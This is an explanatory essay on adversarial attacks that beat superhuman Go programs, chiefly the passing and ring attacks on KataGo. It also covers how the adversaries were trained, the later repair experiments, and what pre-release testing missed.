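AlphaStar's exploiters attacked a program that was still learning, and their training biased them towards human play. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary from scratch against a frozen version of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

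A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but cannot safely play in either one first. A group with no way to live or escape is dead, although its stones stay on the board until someone captures them.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets extra points for moving second, 6.5 in these experiments. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A computer needs a rule to decide this automatically, and the first attack depended on that rule.

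### Why KataGo looked like a hard target

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. With search, it plays far better than the best humans. Its training took 56.6 million games and the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they later found.

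KataGo's creator, David Wu, had also addressed several known weaknesses in Go programs. One involves ladders, in which one side chases the other diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, with only one sensible move each time. Programs also sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to run out of liberties, and they misplay a few complicated openings. Wu could address each problem only after someone had noticed it. He gave KataGo's network hand-coded information about ladders and liberties, and added many opening variations to its training.

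### How the adversary learns

The researchers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they did not use the network's internal parameters, or weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The training differed from ordinary self-play in four ways:

1. **A fresh start.** The adversary began with random parameters and a much smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers against 40 in the strongest victim. Starting from KataGo's own weights would have required more access, and might have produced a slightly better KataGo instead of an unusual opponent.
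2. **A frozen opponent.** The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was its own turn, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's moves and not to imitate them.
3. **A search that predicts the victim.** When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies.
4. **A curriculum.** An untrained player would almost always lose to the full program. KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, so the adversary started against an early one and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games.

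The third change matters most. At a position $x$ where the adversary is to move, its search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation so far after that move, $\pi(x)[c]$ is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move, and $S$ is roughly the number of positions already searched from a given point. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours promising-looking moves that the search has seldom tried. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

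At positions where the victim is to move, the search instead draws a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's network. A self-play program would assume that its opponent finds the best reply the program itself can find, so it would reject a trap that any decent player avoids. The adversary can still choose that trap if KataGo's network usually plays into it.

This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength with search. The researchers also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns, which is more accurate. But an adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would then need about 2.5 million visits per move, so they mostly used the first model.

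"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" evaluates the attack by the compute used to train it as well as by its win rate, since a better Go player trained for longer could also beat KataGo.

### The passing attack

The first adversary trained for 20.4 processor days, or 0.13% of the processor time used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take most of the board, and leaves some stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo then passes, as a player with a large lead might, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The computer scoring rules remove stray stones only from areas that would stay safe even if their owner passed every turn. KataGo's area is not yet that secure, so the stones stay. The empty points around them border both colours and count for neither side, so the adversary's corner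 is enough to win.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 test games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which confirms that early passing caused the defeats.

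Some Go players thought the result had more to do with the scoring than with KataGo. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that players normally capture dead stones before applying such rules, and that the adversary had really lost. Others suspected that KataGo passed early because of settings that make it more pleasant for people to play against.

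Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off, and that KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost. Its network receives the rules as part of its input. Wu estimated that between a few per cent and 20% of the training data used these rules or ones whose differences should not matter here.

The reply shows that KataGo misplayed the game it was set up to play, but the passing attack would gain nothing against a human opponent, or against KataGo under human scoring. The adversary's win rate also fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits, and to zero with 32. KataGo needs about 128 visits to surpass the best humans, so the attack is poor evidence about superhuman play.

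Simple scripts could also exploit this weakness without any training. One that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a script that chose random legal moves anywhere. Neither script worked well once KataGo searched with four visits.

The patch also created a weakness in positions called seki, where whichever side moves first in an area loses its stones there, so both should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had to play there because it could not pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and beat the patched version consistently, though it lost to the original.

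### The ring attack

With the passing trick blocked, Wang and colleagues repeated the training. The new adversary learned the ring attack, which they call the cyclic attack because KataGo's stones form a closed loop. It trained against eleven versions of KataGo in turn, then against the newest version with search raised in steps to 131,072 visits. It had to win 75% of its games at each of these later steps.

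| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search clearly helps KataGo, but no practical amount makes it safe from the adversary, which used only 600 visits in these games. Ten million visits can take KataGo more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows rest on 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

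The adversary trained for 2,223 processor days, 14% of KataGo's total. It played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but the later ones took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so deeply. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical win, against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits:

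1. The adversary opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board that by normal standards is dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary uses its apparently dead stones to help trap the ring. Over more than a hundred moves, it gradually surrounds the ring from outside as well. KataGo often plays elsewhere, possibly because it is already so strong in that area.
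5. At move 189, the adversary closes the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

The strategy risks almost everything on one capture, and when the capture fails, KataGo owns most of the board. FAR AI's page of sample games, *Cyclic attack*, includes ten against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

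Even the games the adversary lost usually involved a ring. In four of the ten losses that the researchers examined, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo escape. In some of these cases, it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, because it modelled KataGo as playing without search. A stronger attacker might therefore have won more often.

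The adversary found another weakness before the ring. About 40% of the way through training, it was beating a KataGo that played without search by luring it into building large groups with few liberties, not all of them rings. That attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary soon turned mostly to rings, but it beat KataGo with search only near the end of training, after it had learned to make the capture unavoidable further in advance.

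### Why KataGo stays confident

KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it is losing. The estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures KataGo's stones.

Wu's explanation is that information about a group travels through the network from point to point. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again without detecting the repetition. It therefore rates the ring as very safe, whatever its real condition.

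The researchers tested part of this idea with pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score and left the same groups alive, but in the examples tested without search, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest differences appeared in a few sets of values at layer 26 of the network, while the values in the layer before were fairly similar.

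This is good evidence that the closed loop causes the error, but it does not show that the network counts liberties twice. The program that FAR AI later built around a different type of network also lost to the ring attack, so the cause may not be specific to KataGo's design. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play probably offered few chances to correct the error.

Search helps only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the danger, because until then it relies on the same mistaken evaluations. Fritz had a similar problem in blocked chess positions, where the draw was too far ahead for its search to reach. For each of ten games that KataGo lost, Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, identified the last position from which it could have won. KataGo had chosen badly in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight.

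The adversary partly overcame this by setting longer traps. In games that an earlier adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In the finished adversary's wins at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo lost at a million visits and let it search a billion positions from each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

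### Against other programs and by hand

Wang and colleagues tested whether other programs shared the weakness by running the adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. Even the best humans almost never beat either program at such settings, but both rates are far below the adversary's 97% against KataGo.

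The gap could mean that the other programs handle rings better, or that the adversary attacked them badly. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's unaided games suggest that the adversary's poor attacks explain much of the gap, at least for Leela Zero. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and, according to FAR AI, won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

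Pelrine's general plan was to build a small group, get the program to surround it, then surround the resulting ring and make its capture certain before the program defended. Meanwhile, Pelrine had to hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Failing to do so led to Pelrine's one loss to the KataGo bot JBXKata005.

Pelrine won more than 90% of his games against that bot, which shows that the exploit does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. In one game, the bot could no longer save the ring at move 189 but did not resign until move 237. Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones. In the nine-stone game, the stones surrounding the ring had obvious gaps, and the bot could easily have saved itself but did not. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

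An attacker therefore does not always need a copy of the program they want to beat. They can train an adversary against an open program, work out how the adversary wins, and try the same strategy on a closed program. Pelrine was already a strong amateur, though, so these results do not show how well a weaker player could carry out the strategy.

The ring adversary plays badly against people. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also put the ring adversary on the public server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In all these games its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of a person's, which may have made it lose some of them. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would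 have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

### Two neighbouring experiments

Timbers and colleagues independently reached a similar result against DeepMind's copy of AlphaZero, using an adversary that also used the victim's choices in its search. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of its games when the victim played without search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits.

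Timbers and colleagues first checked their method in games where they knew or could estimate the best possible result. Against simple opponents, such as a poker player who always calls, it usually achieved at least 95% of that result. The check shows that the method works, but because those opponents were easy to beat, it doesn't show how close the method comes to the worst case for a strong Go program. Training took 100,000 learning steps, compared with 800,000 for the AlphaZero program.

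The strength of their victim is less clear. DeepMind keeps the program private, and it has no record against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits by comparing it with other programs. The estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human. The result therefore supports the view that programs of this type are open to attack, but the KataGo games are much better evidence about superhuman play.

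Lan and colleagues tested their targets on positions from recorded games rather than playing whole games against them. They added one or two stones that should make no difference and looked for cases where the program then made a serious mistake. To evaluate positions, they used a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 simulations per move. A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the stronger KataGo's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. One type of attack succeeded if the program then chose a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least 50 points. The other succeeded if the program's own estimate was wrong by at least that much.

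Against KataGo with 50 simulations, the researchers found a bad move in 68% of the 19 games they tested and a bad estimate in 58%. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, and one success was enough for a game to count, so the percentages do not measure how often a randomly altered position would cause a mistake.

Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm every bad move when the target played without search, but only 70% of the bad moves when it used search. Many of the errors came from the network relying too heavily on the most recent move. Averaging its choices over two orders of the recent moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo without search from 84% to 58%.

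Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered record can imply that KataGo just made a pointless move. An attacker who could force such a move could force a worse one. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. Their experiment shows that strong programs can misjudge simple positions, and the ring attack also shows how an opponent can create such positions.

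### How often would ordinary players meet the ring?

The adversary's win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two sides take each colour equally often, so that perfect play would break even. A 97.3% win rate then gives an average payoff of

$$0.973 - 0.027 = 0.946,$$

when the maximum is 1. At ten million visits, the same calculation gives 0.44.

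These numbers do not measure how often KataGo would lose to players who don't know about the ring. The adversary works towards a ring in nearly every game and gives up most of the board to get one. Ordinary players have no reason to do that, and no one had discovered the exploit in years of public use.

The experiments do not show how many other weaknesses KataGo has, or whether programs for other games have similar ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Wu has since added ring positions to KataGo's training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

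The search that led to the ring attack shows that a failed attack can be misleading. After the researchers blocked early passing, their first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. By the calculation for records without a loss, that puts KataGo's loss rate against that opponent below 0.3%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the same patched program, and it won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search.

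## Repair experiments: what happened when Go programs were trained against the exploit

In December 2022, after the discovery of the ring attack, David Wu began to repair KataGo by starting about one self-play game in 1,250 (0.08%) from a hand-written position based on the ring adversary's strategy. KataGo's developers had earlier used the same method on a notoriously hard problem from an old Japanese collection. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that the program received only the starting positions and had to work out the best moves and evaluations by playing. As Go players online found rings in other arrangements, Wu added positions from those, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

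The repaired program defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, and the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues at FAR AI later tested three kinds of repair and trained new adversaries against each.

### What would count as a repair

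No practical Go program plays perfectly, so the researchers needed a standard short of perfection. They settled on three.

The first standard compares the program with people. A program meets it if a player of ordinary skill could not reliably do much better by taking over some of its moves at any point in a game. Someone who knows how the game will go chooses when the player steps in, so the player does not have to guess when the program is about to fail.

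The second is the cost of an attack. Let $C(\alpha)$ be the computing power needed to train an adversary $\alpha$, which may search no more than the program $\pi$ does. The program's robustness at level $p$ is the cost of the cheapest adversary that holds it to a share $p$ of the wins:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}.$$

Finding an attack that wins with probability $p = 0.5$ never takes more compute than training the program $\pi$ itself, because a copy of $\pi$ would win half the games. Researchers can only find upper limits on the compute required, since an attack that needs less may always exist.

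The third is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. The researchers compared this with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program cannot easily overcome the attack by searching more.

### Training on hand-made positions

The first experiment tested Wu's own repair. The table includes the original attack for comparison, and counts everything spent on an adversary, including the earlier versions it grew out of. (The 2022 network's training cost is a newer and higher estimate than the one Wang and colleagues used, which is why the original attack now comes to 10% of it and not 14%.)

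| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
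| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

By the researchers' estimate, the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to surpass the best humans, so even 512 is a superhuman setting.

The gift attack was new. To get something other than another ring, the researchers started its training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that adversary had discovered rings. It works like this:

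1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, in a place where the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one of its own, which KataGo would normally capture straight back.
3. Capturing it would return the board to exactly how it looked before step 1. The rules in use forbid that, to stop games from going on for ever (Go players call this the superko rule).
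4. KataGo has therefore given away two stones for nothing. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that this also brings one of its dead groups back to life, which costs KataGo far more.

FAR AI's page of sample games, *Positional adversarial training*, calls the gift inexplicable. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a human would connect the stones instead.

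In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained the adversary in the last two rows, which builds a longer and larger ring than the original. They started from an adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained in 2023, which accounted for most of the total compute. The further training took about 290 processor days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. An attacker who keeps old adversaries may therefore be able to adapt one to a repaired program with fairly little compute.

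Wu had other aims besides resisting attacks, and only a few training games in a thousand were devoted to attacks. This repair was not enough, but a program that spent far more of its training on attacks might have done better.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second experiment, Tseng and colleagues trained against the exploit much more heavily. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original ring adversary, and trained them in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to keep up its ordinary play. Once KataGo stopped improving, the adversary trained against the new version until it won most of its games at a chosen search level or reached its computing limit. They ran nine rounds. No one had to write positions by hand, so the method could in principle work for games and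 tasks that nobody understands well.

In each round, KataGo at 256 visits soon beat the adversary it was training against more than 95% of the time. It also kept beating adversaries from earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them. But it seldom reached 100%, even against opponents that were otherwise terrible at Go, and with very little search it kept losing to every adversary.

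The real test was how the final version did against adversaries that it had not trained against. Two of these were fresh ones, trained outside the nine rounds:

| Opponent of the final KataGo | KataGo's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training cost as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| First fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
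| First fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Second fresh adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |

The first fresh adversary started from the early version that had not yet found rings, and it had no access to the intermediate KataGos, but it still ended up using a ring. *Iterated adversarial training*, another FAR AI page of sample games, shows how the adversary gets KataGo to build bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. These are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner can play on the other. In these games the joints become part of a large ring, and the adversary threatens to split them. KataGo then fills its own last liberty, although almost any other move would have been fine.

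All the adversaries from the nine rounds also used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the small group that the adversary builds inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend the same way every time by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

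The results of the middle rounds could easily have misled a developer into thinking KataGo had become safer. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they were attacking, but the ninth-round adversary beat all of those versions, even when those versions searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, and that KataGo had not become any harder to beat.

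The repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired network won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits, which by the Elo formula puts the repaired one about 115 points lower. That loss is small compared with the program's estimated lead over the best human, which was more than 600 points at 512 visits. The computing power required was a more serious drawback, because finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. All nine adversaries also descended from the same ring adversary, so KataGo had practised against a series of similar opponents rather than a wide range.

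### A different kind of network

The third experiment changed the network instead of the training games. KataGo and the other Go programs known to lose to rings use convolutional networks, though for two closed programs this is only likely. Each layer of such a network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu blamed this for the errors about rings. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, lets any point draw information directly from any other.

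Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on games it played against itself, using a recipe much like KataGo's. It was nearly superhuman when FAR AI tested it on the KGS Go server, and it won two of three games against professionals. But the transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring adversary, even with 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Amateurs beat this adversary, so a program near the top human level should lose to it even less often than that.

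The transformer also misjudged rings on boards of only 11×11 points, where information does not have far to travel.

The experiment has some limits. The transformer trained for 563 processor days, about a fortieth of the time spent on the 2022 KataGo network, and it was slower to learn and weaker for the same amount of computing. Some of its mistakes with rings may therefore reflect too little training. The adversary's whole training took more than four times as much computing as the transformer's, although adapting the existing adversary took less, at about 410 processor days.

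### What is left as the cause

The transformer result shows that the problem can occur without convolution, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might still handle rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's network that combined convolution with a transformer. It was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

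The repaired versions trained on many examples in which recognising a ring decided the game, and they still failed on new variations, so a lack of rings in the training games does not fully explain the failures either.

Two main explanations remain. Self-play may let a program settle on a method for judging groups that works in nearly every game it plays against itself. Or the cause may be deep learning more generally, if networks of this kind tend to learn many separate cases where a person would learn one rule.

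The nine rounds seem to be some evidence that self-play isn't the whole explanation, because almost a fifth of KataGo's games in those rounds were against an opponent with a very different style. But the opponents were too similar to each other for the evidence to be conclusive. In the chess experiment by Zahavy and colleagues, practice carried over well only when the positions were varied, and nine closely related rings may not have been varied enough.

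A more direct test would be to train a strong Go network by some method other than ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest two:

- **Policy-space response oracles** keep a growing population of strategies. At each step the program computes a mixture of those it has, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. AlphaStar's league is a relative of this method.
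- **DeepNash** modifies the learning process so that play settles near a Nash equilibrium instead of going round in cycles. Its developers used it for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's.

If a network trained in one of these ways still lost to rings, deep learning would be the more likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a test for full-sized Go.

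### What the repairs did achieve

FAR AI describes as a positive result that blocking any fixed attack was quick and easy. KataGo's developers need only a modest number of games to stop an adversary that does not change. But they could not stop an adaptive attacker, which trains again against the repaired program.

FAR AI's forum post about the work, *Beyond the Board*, adds that attacks on the repaired programs took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended KataGo. The difference depends heavily on how much the program searches. The first fresh adversary was winning over 60% of its games against the ninth-round KataGo at 256 visits after about 500 processor days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the unrepaired program. Its progress was slow above that level. Getting from 256 to 1,024 visits took a little more than four times the computing power, and after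 1,401 days it had levelled off with its 4% win rate at 4,096. The original adversary improved rapidly at higher settings once it could beat the unrepaired KataGo at low search.

Search also helps the repaired networks much more than it helped the original. The 2022 network still lost 72% of its games at ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536 visits, less than a hundredth of the search. But 56% is still a poor result against this kind of opponent, and the researchers found that extra search helped the repaired programs much less against the strongest adversaries than it does in ordinary play. Every repaired program failed outright by the standard based on human play, because an ordinary amateur could have avoided the losing mistakes almost every time. A human expert could also carry out several of the attacks by hand.

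Blocked positions became less of a problem for chess engines partly because the engines grew so strong that people usually lost before they could set one up. Greater strength has not protected KataGo so far, because the adversary does not need to play well in the rest of the game.

For a more complete defence, Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a program can train against many more kinds. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while opponents try to exploit it, so that a winning trick might stop working after a few games.

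### Since 2024

KataGo has kept improving. Its training page records more than 93 million training games since 2020, and in April 2026 the project began using a large new network for self-play. The project rates the strength of its networks from about two million games between them. It warns that this method may inflate the ratings slightly, and says that the games involve a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But none of those networks was trained specifically to exploit another, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well KataGo resists adversaries.

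KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) covers version 1.16.5 and the earlier 1.16 releases, and none of the changes it lists concern rings. The closest is an optional feature from October 2025 for people who use KataGo to study a game. If they step forward through a line of moves until the program finds something it had missed, then step back, it is now more likely to use what it found. This corrects a blind spot after someone has led the program to it, which an opponent in a real game has no reason to do.

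In August 2026 KataGo also moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It mentions no tests against adversaries. FAR AI's experiment is a reason not to assume that the change fixes the ring problem, but it could not rule out that stronger transformers would fix it, and KataGo's may be among them.

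A month earlier, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in Korea after starting each game with two extra stones. In the deciding game, KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours, according to *AI大戰* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026). Shin began with a lead worth about 18.5 points and won by 11.5.

Shin's win did not involve a ring, according to the Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *Go Lives*. Studying KataGo helped Shin in the second game, when it played a very complicated opening sequence that would normally give a human trouble. Shin had learned the right replies from KataGo and memorised them.

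Morse says the obvious ring attacks no longer work against KataGo because its developers trained it on the positions it was getting wrong. He believes many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand, and finds them rather uninteresting because each would last only until the next round of training. That fits the finding that fixed attacks are easy to block. But the ring attack came back in a new form after each round of training that Tseng and colleagues studied, so a weakness can remain after any one version of it is fixed.

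The most recent published tests of KataGo against a newly trained adversary still seem to be those of the May 2024 network. No one appears to have reported a comparable attack on the networks of 2025 and 2026, or a defence that survived one. A player who copies the original ring attack today will probably lose, but someone who trains a new adversary against the current program could probably still beat it at ordinary search settings, since this has happened to every repaired version that researchers have attacked this way. It is unclear how much computation that would take and whether the new attack would work against deep search.

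## What the tests before release missed, and what an exploit says about generality

The programs described so far went through very different tests, and people beat them in very different ways:

| Program | Test before release | Who found a way to win, and how | Time to discovery | Could they repeat it? | Did developers repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess engines | Mostly games against other engines | Chess masters, by steering into blocked positions | Years of work from the 1980s on | Yes, against many engines | Partly, but engines became too strong for people to use it |
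| OpenAI Five | Showmatches, ending with a 2–0 win over the world champions | Public teams, by trial and error | About six hours to the first win | One team won ten games in a row | No, OpenAI closed the trial |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Ten secret games against two professionals | MaNa, by harassing its base | His first game against that agent | Within the game, but he got no rematch | DeepMind rebuilt the program, but nobody retested the trick in public |
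| KataGo | Mostly games between its own versions | A trained adversary, then Pelrine by hand | About three years of public use | Yes, in most games | Against fixed attacks, but not retrained ones |

The OpenAI Five row is the least certain, because it is unclear how the team that won ten games in a row played. OpenAI's 2017 one-on-one bot is a clearer example from the same game, because players beat it by leading its creeps around the map.

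### What the tests had in common

Nearly all the opponents in these tests were trying to play well. Professionals used KataGo to practise and to check their own games, so they had no reason to play the poor moves that the ring attack needs. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that members of an online group do collect positions that KataGo misreads, so that it can train on them. But these positions are usually very complicated fights, whereas the ring is a simple shape that players seldom build. DeepMind's anonymous ladder test was also designed to use opponents who were trying to play well. OpenAI is the exception, since it twice invited the public to look for weaknesses.

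The showmatches were also much too short. OG played two games against OpenAI Five, and MaNa had played AlphaStar only five times before he beat it. A few hundred more games would have made little difference for KataGo. Its creator, David Wu, estimated in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings probably arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A thousand ordinary test games would contain about one such ring at most, and the opponent would still have to notice that KataGo was misjudging it.

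AlphaStar is the clearest case of testing without rematches, because DeepMind gave the professionals a new agent for every game and later hid the program's identity on the ladder. By contrast, the masters who learned to beat Rybka needed many attempts against an engine that did not change.

Even a short series can lead to a different conclusion than a single game would, as Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo did. According to Morse, KataGo's strange third move in the first game convinced Shin that it was playing to exploit him, so he played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. Shin adjusted and won the next two games.

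OpenAI Five and the first AlphaStar passed their tests in reduced versions of their games. OpenAI Five's matches used 17 heroes out of 117, and AlphaStar's ten secret wins were all Protoss against Protoss on one map. Such restrictions leave out situations in which the program might fail, and can also remove options an attacker would use. For example, OpenAI Five's opponents could not choose the heroes best suited to split-pushing. But KataGo and the chess engines had weaknesses in the full game, so lifting the restrictions would not have been enough.

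In chess and Go, a program's estimate of its own position often stayed high when it was in trouble. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% until a move or two before the capture, and Stockfish rated itself seven pawns ahead in a drawn fortress. These estimates come from the same evaluation that causes the mistake, so developers can't use them as an independent check on it.

Checking the estimates against results would not have helped much either. Suppose KataGo reports a 99% chance of winning in each of 100,000 games, 50 of which contain a ring, and it loses all 50. If it wins 99% of the others, it wins 98.95% overall, and a tester would conclude that the estimates were accurate.

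### Where the cases disagree

Dota players found several exploits in the 2017 bot during a single event, while Go players had KataGo for about three years and missed the ring exploit. The number of people with access can't explain the difference. OpenAI asked the Dota players to break its bot, which must have helped.

The exploits also differ in how soon a beginner would see them working. A player who leads away a few creeps sees at once that the bot's creeps follow, and can build on that. The ring attack gives up most of the board and gains nothing until the capture, often more than a hundred moves later, so someone who stumbled on half of it would see only a badly lost game.

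Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* quotes a message from Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo. They first built by hand a board position that KataGo completely misjudged, which convinced them that it had major blind spots. After that, it "wasn't that hard" to find an attack. The message dates from November 2022, and it is unclear whether it refers to the ring attack or the earlier passing attack. Either way, showing a program a few odd positions takes far less work than training an adversary, and any developer could do it before release.

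Chess engines largely outgrew their weakness as they grew stronger, but KataGo did not, because an attacker who is losing everywhere else on the board can still win by capturing one ring of stones. Greater strength therefore protects a program mainly against exploits that require the attacker to keep up in the rest of the game.

### Can developers buy skill?

An exploit proves that a program fails somewhere, but people disagree about what it shows about generality. Chollet argues that a winning record was never good evidence of generality.

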